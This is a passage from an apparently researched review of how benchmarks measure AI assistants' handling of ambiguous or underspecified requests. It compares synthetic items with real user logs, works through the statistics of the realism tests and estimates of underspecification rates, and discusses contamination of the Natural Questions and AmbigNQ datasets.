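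Part of the fall in scores follows from the grading. The grader compares a report about trapping fungi in general with a question the agent never saw, about one species. This fairly measures what the user loses, but the agent made a mistake only if it should have asked for clarification. When questions lacked all the important details, GPT-5.4 asked in only 13–18% of runs and the other two agents in at most 2%. The agents usually answered without mentioning that anything was missing.

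Some agents stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, their reports lost more marks than reports by agents that noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice the gaps that are hardest to fill. If so, the assumptions themselves may do no harm.

### Attaching an ambiguous question to a conversation

MTRAG-UN is a benchmark of conversations in which the model answers using documents it retrieves. He and colleagues followed its method to build their dataset, ClariEdge. An annotator picks a category with several instances in the documents, such as fast-food chains, and writes a question that mentions only the category: "How did the fast food chain establish a significant presence in the US?" The researchers later attach this question to the end of an existing conversation and retrieve passages for it. The passages describe In-N-Out Burger, Jack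 in the Box and other chains, so the assistant has to ask which one the user means.

Unlike CLAMBER's standalone questions, these items test whether a model can use a conversation to infer what the user means. But other people wrote the earlier turns without the last question in mind. A real user who writes "the fast food chain" has usually just mentioned one or read about one elsewhere, but the annotator wasn't thinking of any particular chain, so the conversation contains no hint of one.

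### How labels fail

The researchers also had a language model, Mistral-Large-3, write ambiguous final questions. It received 793 conversations in one version of the task and 228 longer ones in another, where it was also told to reason step by step and check its own work. People then reviewed all the questions. They found so many mistakes that the researchers built a separate category from them, CLEAR-hard, with 821 questions that look ambiguous but have a clear meaning in the conversation.

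One of these questions is "When are the services of this division available?", which Mistral treated as ambiguous even though the user had already said, "I work in the Northeast division". It made similar mistakes with comparisons and very short questions. After a discussion of several products, a user who asks "Which one has the best battery life?" wants them all compared, and a user who asks "Price?" wants the price of each. A benchmark without human review would reward an assistant for replying "Which one do you mean?", even though users would find that reply tiresome.

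People find these cases difficult too. Two of the paper's authors separately labelled 80 examples and disagreed on only four, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.875 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, with a maximum of 1). But all four were among the 20 CLEAR-hard examples, so the annotators disagreed on a fifth of the cases that need careful judgement. Overall agreement was high because most of the sample was easy.

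Labels can also be wrong when researchers start from a complete request, because the original may be less complete than they think. Li and colleagues give CodeLlama-70B's response to "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'" as an example of poor handling of vague terms. The model sorted the list in ascending order without asking, which they count as a failure because it picked the order arbitrarily. But the original request didn't give an order either, and Python sorts in ascending order by default, so the model's response did what the original asked.

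A missing detail may also make no difference. One of Wen and colleagues' questions was how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, a skin disease. DR Tulu scored full marks with and without the words "moderate-to-severe", because its report covered severe cases anyway. A good answer didn't depend on those words, so the shorter question wasn't underspecified. In another case, GPT-5.4 mini replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", and DR Tulu's score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

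Researchers who relabelled 1,928 questions from ClearVQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions about images, judged 51.6% of them to be ambiguous. If a benchmark treated them all as ambiguous, a model would lose marks for sensibly answering almost half of them directly.

### Expert ratings of realism

To test whether ClarEval's items were realistic, Li and colleagues had two experts rate 50 of them alongside a set of real questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. The experts rated how natural each one sounded on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing its source. ClarEval averaged 4.12 (standard deviation 0.6) and Stack Overflow averaged 4.25 (standard deviation 0.8). The researchers call the scores "statistically indistinguishable" and conclude that their method successfully imitates the vagueness of real questions.

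That conclusion doesn't follow, because such a small test could easily miss a difference. Suppose there were also 50 Stack Overflow questions, and that each item counts once. The standard error of the difference between the averages is then

√(0.6²/50 + 0.8²/50) ≈ 0.14

and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.14, or about −0.15 to 0.41.

The data are therefore consistent with a small advantage for ClarEval, no difference, or an advantage of more than half a standard deviation for real questions. To show that the two are equivalent, the researchers would first have to decide how large a difference they could ignore, then obtain an interval that lies entirely within that margin. With a margin of 0.3 points and the same averages and spreads, this would take about 133 items in each set.

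The ratings also measure only how natural the questions sound. "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them" would deserve a good score because it is natural English, even if no programmer ever sent it. Stack Overflow is an imperfect comparison too. People there have more reason to be thorough than someone typing to an assistant that answers at once, because they write for strangers who can't see their code and may not reply for hours.

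*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it includes both real and synthetic gaps. It tests whether models notice when the description of a research method is too incomplete for someone to implement it in code. The 163 real gaps come from GitHub discussions and reproducibility reports, and they caused trouble for people who tried to use or reproduce published work. The researchers made another 497, each by changing one essential detail in an otherwise complete description.

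Two machine-learning researchers judged 50 descriptions of each kind, real and synthetic, without knowing which were which. They considered 93% of the real gaps and 91% of the synthetic ones realistic. The two sets also scored within four percentage points of each other on whether the gap was valid, whether it mattered for the implementation and whether the proposed clarification would settle it.

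Yet the synthetic gaps were easier for models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, accepted 31% of the descriptions with real gaps as complete, but only 5% of those with synthetic gaps. One of the real gaps it missed was in a description of a neural network, which left out a function needed to calculate the attention scores. The researchers also told models where the gap was and had them ask for the missing information. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 81% of the real gaps and 96% of the synthetic ones. Across 13 models and three tasks, models scored higher on synthetic gaps in 38 of 39 comparisons.

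The models' ranking also changed. On the task of asking for the missing information, Kimi K3 fell from fourth with synthetic gaps to eleventh with real ones, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from twelfth to fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were the top two on both. The rankings are based on averages over a few hundred items at most, so some of the changes are probably due to chance, but the synthetic results could mislead a developer choosing among the other models.

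The real gaps are mostly ambiguous descriptions, especially of procedures, while the synthetic ones are more often missing steps. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between 81% and 96%, because that measure weights every category of gap equally. The synthetic gaps must have been easier within at least some categories, and Ma and colleagues observe that they were generally more explicit. A person who sees a synthetic gap together with its explanation can confirm that it is realistic without noticing how much easier it would have been to find than a real one.

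Ma and colleagues reconstructed all the descriptions, including those of the real gaps, from papers, code and discussions, rather than using text that one researcher had handed to another. The two sets may therefore have looked alike partly because they went through a similar process.

### Telling generated questions from human ones

Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini remove details from the 176 final questions from their user logs, which gave 486 shortened versions. To test how realistic these were, they showed GPT-4o each version next to the user's original question and had it pick the one a machine had written. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, with the order shuffled each time. Random guessing would give 50%.

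These figures are only a lower bound on how distinguishable the questions are. If one judge is right 58% of the time, a better judge might reach 80%. GPT-4o had no training on this task and couldn't learn from earlier pairs which of the rewriting model's habits to look for. A person from the user's field might also spot a phrase that no colleague would use.

It is also unclear how far GPT-4o did better than chance. If the 486 pairs were independent, guessing would produce a result between about 46% and 54% in 19 runs out of 20. But most users' questions appear in several pairs, so the true range is wider. The 58% result suggests a real difference, but guessing could have produced the 54%.

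The test also used different questions from those in the benchmark. The shortened versions given to GPT-4o were made from questions by the same users whose first attempts they were compared with, so they probably kept some of each user's wording. UNDERSPEC-DR itself consists of shortened benchmark questions, which were originally careful, complete questions from a different source.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained a classifier for shopping conversations in which a user mentions an item, such as "that jacket", and the assistant may have to ask questions to find out which one. Only 162 of the 11,082 training examples needed exactly three questions. To get more examples that need several questions, the researchers changed which items the user could have meant, and which one was correct, in existing ambiguous conversations. This produced 18,600 synthetic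 examples without any invented dialogue.

Their classifier, which only counts words and pairs of words, separated the synthetic examples from the originals with an AUC of 0.70. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen synthetic example higher than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The classifier could recognise the synthetic set mainly because it had far more examples that need two or three questions, not because of odd wording. These examples tend to start from vaguer requests: 35% of users' requests in the synthetic set name a type, colour or pattern, compared with 53% in the original data. When Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared only examples that needed the same number of questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above the 0.50 to 0.57 that the same classifier reached on two random halves of the original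 data.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy used the synthetic examples only for training and reported all their results on the original data. But a benchmark made of such examples would misrepresent how often each kind of request occurs, even though every sentence in it would come from the source conversations.

### Realistic items in the wrong proportions

A benchmark therefore has to meet two conditions before its average score applies to real users. Each kind of request must be as difficult as the real thing, and the kinds must occur in the right proportions. If *w* is the share of requests of one kind and *s* is the model's score on that kind, the average over all kinds is

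average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Suppose a model handles 80% of questions like the one about the Harry Potter film and 20% of requests like the wedding speech. It would score 74% on a benchmark where nine out of ten items resemble the film question, but handle only 26% of users' requests if nine out of ten of those resemble the wedding speech. The benchmark score would be 48 points too high even if every item were copied from a real request. People rating items one at a time can't detect this error, because they can't tell from a single item how common that kind of request is.

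In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) measured such a mismatch for a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents with Google's Gemini Notebook, and collected 322 more by asking students what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8. A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote questions such as "Session end date?" and "Timetable?"

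A student could have written the long question, but the generated questions as a whole had a different mix of topics from the students' questions. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but 8% of the generated ones. Another 7.5% of the students' questions concerned the academic calendar, which the generator never covered. It overrepresented questions about thesis procedures by a factor of about five.

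The mismatch had a large effect on scores. Kucia and Gawlik measured how often a search system put the right page among its top five results. Three systems did so for 82–90% of the generated questions but only 53–55% of the students' questions. A rule that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages scores 54.5% on the students' questions, the same as the best of the three systems, and 23.3% on the generated ones. The rule relies on hindsight, since someone has to know which pages students want most. But its results show that a score can depend heavily on how demand is spread over the pages, regardless of how well a system understands a question.

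Kucia and Gawlik also argue that the generated questions favoured the wrong system. The system that scored highest on them, at 0.896, scored 0.527 on the students' questions, while a simpler and faster system scored 0.545. That gap amounts to three of the 165 usable student questions, so the evidence supports a tie more than a reversal, though a tie is still a reason to choose the faster system.

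Only 165 of the students' questions were usable, because the other 49% had no single page that answered them. Some depended on the student's own situation or on live data, and others were too ambiguous to match to a page. The generator started from the pages, so every question it produced had an answer, and the generated set included no requests that an assistant should clarify or decline.

These results come from a survey at one faculty, not from live traffic, and Kucia and Gawlik point out that people may write more briefly in a survey than they would to an assistant. Their study also wasn't designed to measure ambiguity. But researchers who generate ambiguous requests from documents or complete questions are also limited by their starting material.

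UNDERSPEC-DR has this problem even though its categories come from user logs. Missing preferences account for 29% of the gaps Wen and colleagues found in the logs, but only 14% of the benchmark's 1,036 versions with one type of information removed. A rewriting model can only remove preferences that the original question states, and benchmark questions often don't state any. Of the 500 questions sampled from ResearchQA, 27 contained something the model could remove.

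Researchers who know how common each kind of request is in real use can weight the benchmark's items to match. Weighting doesn't help with kinds of request that are missing from the benchmark, such as the academic calendar questions, and it can't make up for synthetic items that are too easy. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries before deployment and comparing them with the synthetic set. A sample of 100 would reveal that class schedules come up far more often in students' questions than in the generated ones. But a kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic would be absent from more than a third of such samples.

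## What real users leave out, as measured in logs

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), part of a regular series called Signals, covers messages that people sent to ChatGPT between July 2024 and September 2026. An automated classifier gives each sampled message a topic and an intent. Signals has no label for ambiguity or underspecification, so it shows which requests are common but not how many of them leave something out. Estimates of that number come from much smaller studies of public chat data and vary widely.

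### What people use ChatGPT for

OpenAI samples a million messages a month from adults with personal accounts, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). Three topics made up about 70% of the sample in September 2026. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a similar count that researchers at OpenAI and Harvard published in 2025.

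| Topic | 2025 paper, mid-2025 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring | 29% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 24% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 24% | 20.2% |

The largest topic includes how-to questions, which the grammatical patterns behind Natural Questions mostly failed to pick up.

The fall in information seeking comes from a change of method. The share for June 2025 is 18.3% in Signals and 24% in the paper, although both use the same classifier prompts. Within Signals, the share has risen since then. Search Engine Journal notes that the 2025 researchers took one message from each conversation, whereas Signals samples messages. If one person asks about the Harry Potter film in a single message and another sends ten messages about a wedding speech, the film question is half of the conversations but only one in eleven messages. If people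 who look up facts tend to have short conversations, counting conversations gives them more weight. The sampling method would also affect any estimate of how many requests are ambiguous.

OpenAI also sorts messages by intent. People are "asking" when they want information or advice, "doing" when they want ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" when they want neither. The film question counts as asking, and the wedding speech as doing. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* gives the 2025 paper's shares as 52% asking, 35% doing and 14% expressing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) gives 42.1%, 39.8% and 18.1% respectively, taken from Signals. Judging by the 28.1% share it gives for writing, its Signals figures probably reflect months well before September 2026.

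Users' intent depends heavily on whether they are at work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as elsewhere, and that "asking" is the largest category outside work. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that work requests have fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total.

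Seeking information is the ChatGPT topic closest to AmbigNQ, whose questions have short factual answers. It accounts for about a fifth of messages, but it also includes recipes and questions about products for sale. Google's annotators found a short answer for 35% of the questions in NQ's training data. If the same share held for information-seeking messages, such questions would make up about 7% of ChatGPT traffic. That estimate could be too high, because every NQ question already had a Wikipedia page near the top of its search results, or too low, because some tutoring questions are factual. A range from a few per cent to a fifth seems reasonable, which would mean that at least four-fifths of messages are unlike the benchmark's questions.

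Signals leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The 4.6% that *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) gives for coding help is therefore weak evidence about professional programmers. According to the method OpenAI (2026) described in February, Signals also excludes people who have opted out of letting the company train on their data, which those with confidential material have the most reason to do.

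### Two estimates, 23% and 75%

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, studied whether models show users only a narrow selection of the valid answers to a question. To check that real questions have several valid answers, they sampled WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. A language model labelled more than 75% of the sample as underspecified.

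An older estimate is much lower. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers produced for training an open-source assistant. Their classifier labelled more than 23% of requests critically underspecified, and the rest either slightly underspecified or sufficiently specified.

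| | Kirsten and colleagues | Herlihy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 500 WildChat queries | 600 OpenAssistant queries |
| Selection | English, not flagged as toxic or harmful, sent to GPT-4 models, 15–100 characters long, ending in a question mark | English, at least three words |
| Labeller | GPT-4o | A classifier built on a language model |
| What counts | The query lacks the detail needed for a concrete answer | Important factors are missing, and a high-quality answer is difficult without them |
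| Share | Over 75% | Over 23% |

Almost none of this difference is due to chance. For random samples of these sizes, the margin of error is about four percentage points for the first figure and three for the second.

The definitions probably explain much more. Kirsten and colleagues label "Why do people lie?" underspecified because the person might want a psychological, social or philosophical explanation. But an assistant can cover all three in a few paragraphs, and most people would be happy with that. They give the same label to "Which continent is the most diverse?", which is a better candidate for a clarifying question because the answer depends on whether the user means languages, wildlife or something else.

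GPT-4o may also have labeled some queries underspecified because they had many valid answers, not because they lacked a detail. The researchers' prompt asked it first how many valid answers a query had, then whether the query was underspecified. It found several valid answers for 288 queries and infinitely many for another 89, together 75% of the sample, which is almost the same as the share it called underspecified. The researchers' framework treats these properties as separate. It counts "Write a poem about AI" as fully specified, although endless different poems would satisfy it. The similar totals are a reason to check whether the same queries received both labels, which the totals alone don't show.

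Herlihy and colleagues also use a broad definition, under which a request is underspecified whenever it doesn't determine what the user wants. By this standard, nearly every request is underspecified, because people rarely spell out everything they want. The classifier makes the definition usable by sorting requests into three groups according to how much the missing details matter. The 23% therefore depends on what the labeller regards as a high-quality answer. One labeller might accept a wedding speech without any names as a decent template, and another might call it useless.

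The two samples are too different to subtract one figure from the other and conclude that about half of all requests have minor gaps. Herlihy and colleagues point out that many OpenAssistant users had experience writing prompts, and they expect novices to leave out more. Some of the volunteers were also presumably making up requests for the dataset, with no problem of their own to solve.

Different definitions also explain why the earlier estimates for search queries range from about half of AmbigNQ's questions to roughly 0.3% of web searches, so a rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

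### Errors by the model that does the labelling

Language models produced both sets of labels. If a labeller correctly flags a share *s* of the underspecified requests and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the rate it reports is

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If *s* were 90% and *f* were 10%, which would be good accuracy for such a vague concept, a reported 23% would mean a true rate of about 16%, and a reported 75% would mean about 81%. Errors of this size would matter to anyone using either figure, but correcting them would widen the gap between the two.

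Neither study offers good evidence about the real error rates. In the study that produced the WildChat figure, two of the researchers checked 100 labels from GPT-4o and GPT-5, and their final judgements matched the models' every time. But those labels came from other experiments with simpler tasks, such as finding the name of the person an article was about. Herlihy and colleagues checked their classifier on synthetic requests. The IdeaAMBIG results suggest that synthetic gaps are often easier to spot than real ones, so accuracy on synthetic requests may overstate accuracy on real ones. People would have to label a few hundred requests from the same logs to settle this.

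### Short questions without their conversations

The question-mark rule in the WildChat study excludes most instructions, such as "Write a speech for my sister's wedding". The 100-character limit excludes messages in which people explain their situation at length. So the 75% figure applies to short questions, and no figure is available for the rest of the log.

This leaves the overall rate uncertain. If 30% of requests were short questions of this kind and 75% of those were underspecified, they would contribute 22.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The other 70% could contribute anywhere from 0 to 70 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 22.5% to 92.5%. Longer requests probably leave out less information, but requests for a piece of writing probably require more.

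GPT-4o also received each query without the preceding messages, so it may have flagged follow-ups such as "Is there a cheaper one?" that those messages made clear. The share of follow-ups in the sample is unknown, so the size of this effect is also unknown.

Labeling only the first message can also overstate the problem of missing details, because a user may start with a rough request and plan to add details after seeing the answer. In the Australian part of WildChat, Ma and colleagues found that conversations about tutoring and about health, fitness or self-care averaged 3.13 turns, while translation averaged 1.35. They associate the longer conversations with clarification and refinement. But people may also keep talking because they have new questions, so the number of turns doesn't measure how much was missing at the start.

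Herlihy and colleagues suggest that users leave things out because putting every preference into words takes effort, and people are used to others filling in the gaps. Leaving something out can be sensible if the first answer comes quickly and is easy to correct, but it is less so when an agent will work for an hour before the user sees anything.

### What changes when someone fills in the gaps

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm done by missing details rather than how common they are. Its benchmark, HAERAE-Vision, contains 653 questions that people posted with pictures on Korean websites. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to state what the original had left implicit, and three annotators checked and corrected the results. For example, "How do I remove this?", asked about something on a ceiling, became a question about how to remove the metal fitting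 left after detaching a white ceiling hook hanger.

Each question has a checklist of one to five things a good answer should include, and another model gives each item full, half or no credit.

| Model | Average score, original questions | Average score, rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% |

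All six models tested on both the original and rewritten questions scored higher on the rewritten ones, by 8 to 22 percentage points. Choi and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most. GPT-5 Nano's result fits this, but GPT-5 Mini gained less than the larger GPT-5, so size can't fully explain the gains. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by 7.6 points, while rewriting the questions without search raised it by 9.6. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

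The researchers argue that much of the difficulty comes from underspecified questions rather than the limits of the models, but the rewrites don't fully separate the two. GPT-5.1 had instructions to add information from the picture to the question, and in the ceiling example the picture already showed the fitting. The user's words were incomplete, but a person who also saw the picture may have understood them perfectly. Part of the improvement probably comes from telling the model what it should have seen in the picture.

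In other cases, the original question relied on knowledge that only some readers share. A player asked whether there were more baby dragons "besides those 3", and the rewritten question identifies the game as *Genshin Impact* and names the character who gives the quest. Someone who plays the game might not need those details, so whether the request is underspecified depends on who receives it. This makes it hard to give the request one correct label.

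HAERAE-Vision kept only 0.76% of the 86,052 questions collected for it, so it also can't show how often real users leave out information. The numbers below are approximate, except for the first and last.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect questions with pictures and answers from nine websites | 86,052 |
| Remove unsafe, subjective or time-sensitive questions | 43,400 |
| Remove questions that three strong models answered well | 5,400 |
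| Remove questions that a model could answer about as well without the picture | 1,000 |
| Remove questions that any human annotator rejected | 653 |

Nearly every filtering step affects which kinds of missing detail remain in the questions. Removing subjective questions excludes many that depend on taste. The third step discards questions that models answered well despite any missing details, so rewriting would probably help less across all the questions people posted. Human annotators could also reject a question for being unclear, as Google's annotators could when they built Natural Questions. HAERAE-Vision is good evidence that clearer questions can help a great deal, but it would be wrong to expect an 8-to-22-point improvement on ordinary traffic.

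### Public logs are samples too

WildChat is the obvious source of real requests because anyone can download it, but the people who accepted its offer of free access may not be typical users. Ma and colleagues compared 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia with OpenAI's global figures.

| | WildChat, Australia | Signals, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
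| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |

The researchers suggest that Australians may use ChatGPT more for getting things done. They also warn that the two sources select users differently, cover different periods and classify requests differently. Those differences could easily account for the whole gap.

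There are signs that a small number of very active users produced much of the Australian data. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the conversations, a share that such a group could produce. Self-expression stayed mostly below 10% through 2023 and 2024, then reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. National habits don't usually change that fast, so the mix of people using the free service may have changed. A researcher who sampled only the last few months would get a very different picture of what Australians want from an assistant.

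The labels for intent also look inconsistent. The "asking" label is supposed to include requests for information, but only 13.9% of conversations have it, while 20.2% have seeking information as their topic. So at least 6% of all conversations were labelled as seeking information but given a different intent. Ma and colleagues reused OpenAI's classifier prompts without validating them again on this data. The gap between 74.8% and 39.8% for "doing" probably reflects some difference in labelling as well as any difference in use.

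The mix of requests affects the overall rate of underspecification. If 60% of doing requests, 30% of asking requests and no expressing requests were underspecified, the overall rate would be 49% with the Australian mix but 37% with the Signals mix, even though people left out just as much in each kind of request. Researchers could correct for this by reporting a rate for each intent or topic, but the 23% and 75% figures each cover a whole sample.

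Other public logs are skewed in other ways. ShareGPT contains conversations that people chose to upload through a browser extension. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 classify 94,145 pieces of these conversations and found that about 20% were coding help, compared with 4.6% in Signals for September 2026. The figures are three years apart and the categories may not match exactly, but people who install an extension to share their chats are also more likely than most to write code.

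OpenAI's sample avoids this kind of selection, but outsiders can't use it to count ambiguous requests. OpenAI says it designed Signals so that people do not read users' private conversations, and it publishes no message text. Without the text, nobody outside the company can check a label against the request. Public logs allow such checks, but the people in them are not representative of users in general. A company could better estimate how many requests are ambiguous by having a model label its real traffic and having people label a smaller set from users who agree to it. The human labels would give at least an estimate of the model's errors.

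### Facts about the world and facts about the user

Whatever the true rate, the information users leave out in these logs is mostly of a different kind from what is missing in AmbigNQ's questions. Most of AmbigNQ's ambiguity is about which event, property or entity a question refers to, and the possible readings are in Wikipedia. Many requests to assistants instead leave out facts about the user.

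| Request | What is missing | Where the assistant could find it |
|---|---|---|
| "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car." | The city, the time, the length of stay and the budget | The city perhaps from the user's location, the rest from the user |
| Little-known YouTube channels about science and technology | Which channels the user already knows | The user |
| "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why." | What happened between them, and what kind of help the user wants | The user |
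| "How do I remove this?" | What "this" is | The picture |
| A drive from London to Nice and back to Calais in an electric car | The car's range, the budget and what the passengers enjoy | The user |

Herlihy and colleagues used a classifier that labeled the first three requests critically underspecified. The fourth is from HAERAE-Vision, and the fifth is from ShareGPT.

The traveller in the last example gives several dates, mentions that the car needs charging and sets a limit of five hours' driving a day. That is much more detail than most people would put into a search engine, and an assistant could already draft a sensible route. But the traveller also says that everything else is undecided. Asking about every missing detail would be annoying, because some of them are decisions the traveller hopes the assistant will help with. The car's range is worth asking about, because a wrong guess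 could leave the family stranded.

An assistant can answer the film question by giving both release dates, but it has no list of possible histories to look up for the person whose friend has stopped talking. Helping that person takes skills that AmbigNQ doesn't test: working out which facts would change the advice, and perhaps whether the user wants an explanation, a way to repair the friendship or just sympathy.

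The two kinds overlap. More than one city has a 72nd Street, so the parking request contains an ambiguous name of the sort AmbigNQ covers, as well as gaps that only the driver can fill. "Which continent is the most diverse?" resembles AmbigNQ's questions about properties, such as whether a bonus episode counts as part of a season. An assistant that is good at listing the possible readings can help real users with requests like these.

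Some of the information missing from a user's text may be in an attached file. Herlihy and colleagues imagine a user who asks whether an outfit is suitable for an event that evening, which an assistant can't judge without knowing about the clothes and the event. A photo would show the clothes but wouldn't describe the event. OpenAI reports that 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026 involved creating, analysing or finding images and other media. A text-only benchmark can't test whether a model checks an attachment before asking a question.

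The WildChat and OpenAssistant percentages don't show how common each kind of gap is. The gaps in the logs behind UNDERSPEC-DR are sorted by type, but those logs come from only three people. The comparison with AmbigNQ therefore rests on what people use assistants for and on examples, which researchers tend to choose for their clarity.

Ouyang and colleagues compared the ShareGPT requests with 2,911 public datasets. More than two-thirds of the datasets were for question answering or text classification, and over 80% drew their text mainly from Wikipedia and news. Almost all of the ShareGPT requests asked for free-form text. Advice, planning, design and evaluation each made up only 2.5–4% of the requests but together came to about 12%, and the datasets rarely covered them. A good answer in these tasks often depends on who is asking, and a dataset built from encyclopedia articles has no information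 about that person.

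## Contamination and ageing of Natural Questions data

Natural Questions (NQ) has been public since 2019 and AmbigNQ since 2020, so the training data of a model tested today may include their questions, their answers, or the rewritten questions that AmbigNQ's annotators produced for each reading. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions, answers or labels, and they usually worry that it inflates scores. On ambiguous questions it can also lower them, because a model that has memorised one answer may give it without mentioning the others.

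The correct answers to some of the benchmark's questions have changed since annotators recorded them, so a model can lose marks for giving the current answer even if it was never trained on the benchmark.

### Four routes into a model's training

Some of NQ-Open's test questions are nearly identical to its training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 63.6% of the test answers also appear as answers in the training set. Three expert annotators then compared 1,000 test questions with training questions that had similar answers. For 32.5% of these test questions, the training set contained a paraphrase with the same answer. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is in the test set, and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" is in the training set.

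The table gives the percentage of NQ-Open questions that some systems of the time answered exactly right.

| System | All test questions | Paraphrase in training set | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads Wikipedia passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, which answers from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, which answers from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
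| A program that repeats the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Developers had trained these models directly on NQ, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current assistant would perform. But they do show how well a model can score on this dataset from memory alone. BART did no better than a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

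For ambiguous questions, 32.5% is probably too low an estimate of duplication, because the annotators counted two questions as duplicates only if they had the same answer. Suppose a training question about the Harry Potter film had the premiere date as its answer, and the matching test question had the date of the cinema release. The annotators wouldn't count that pair, even though a model would have learned one reading of the test question from the training data.

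Models can also give memorised answers to new questions. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) looked at questions that combine familiar elements in a new way. T5-11B answered 17% of these correctly, but 63% of its answers had appeared in its training data. At least 45% of its answers were therefore wrong answers that had appeared in training.

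Copies of benchmark questions on the web can also contaminate training data. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched web text for questions from 24 benchmarks and found copies on quiz sites, in other benchmarks, and in papers and blogs that print a question as an example. NQ wasn't among the 24, but the paper by Min and colleagues uses the film question as its opening example and prints both rewrites and both dates next to it, so training data that includes the paper includes the full solution.

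Developers also train models on research datasets deliberately. Instruction-tuning collections such as FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions turn existing datasets into instructions with sample responses, and readers can check their task lists for NQ and AmbigQA. Such training probably influences a model more than a stray web page does, since it can include many questions in the test's format. It can also include questions that other researchers reserve for evaluation. Lewis and colleagues note that T5-11B's training included NQ-Open's development questions, from which AmbigNQ's development questions come.

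The remaining route for contamination is AmbigNQ's rewrites. Min and colleagues intended most of AmbigNQ for training, and trained their own models first on NQ-Open and then on AmbigNQ. ASQA and CAmbigNQ build on the same annotations, so a model can learn them without seeing AmbigNQ itself. A model also doesn't have to memorise a particular test question, because it could learn common edits and apply them wherever they fit. The 100 most frequent edits, which include adding a year and changing "who" to "which group", make up 36% of all the edits in AmbigNQ's development data.

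### Which way contamination pushes a score

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes test items that appear in training data with their labels from those that appear without them, and *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) calls exposure to the labels the most harmful kind of contamination. This distinction is too coarse for AmbigNQ because its questions have two sets of labels, one from NQ's annotators, who usually gave one answer, and one from AmbigNQ's, who looked for all the answers.

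Suppose a model has memorised the film question with the answer 16 November 2001. It gives that date and fails a test of whether it detects ambiguity, though it might have detected the same ambiguity in a question about a film it hadn't memorised. Another model has memorised the rewrites, one about the Odeon Leicester Square and one about cinemas. It gives both dates and passes, even if it would miss the same ambiguity in a question about any other film.

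| Route | What the model may have learned | Likely effect on noticing ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between NQ's training and test sets | One answer to almost the same question | Lower score |
| Copies on the web | The question alone, with one answer, or with every reading | Depends on the page |
| Instruction tuning on NQ | One answer, and a habit of answering briefly and at once | Lower score, perhaps on new questions too |
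| AmbigNQ's rewrites | Every reading, and the usual ways to separate them | Higher score |

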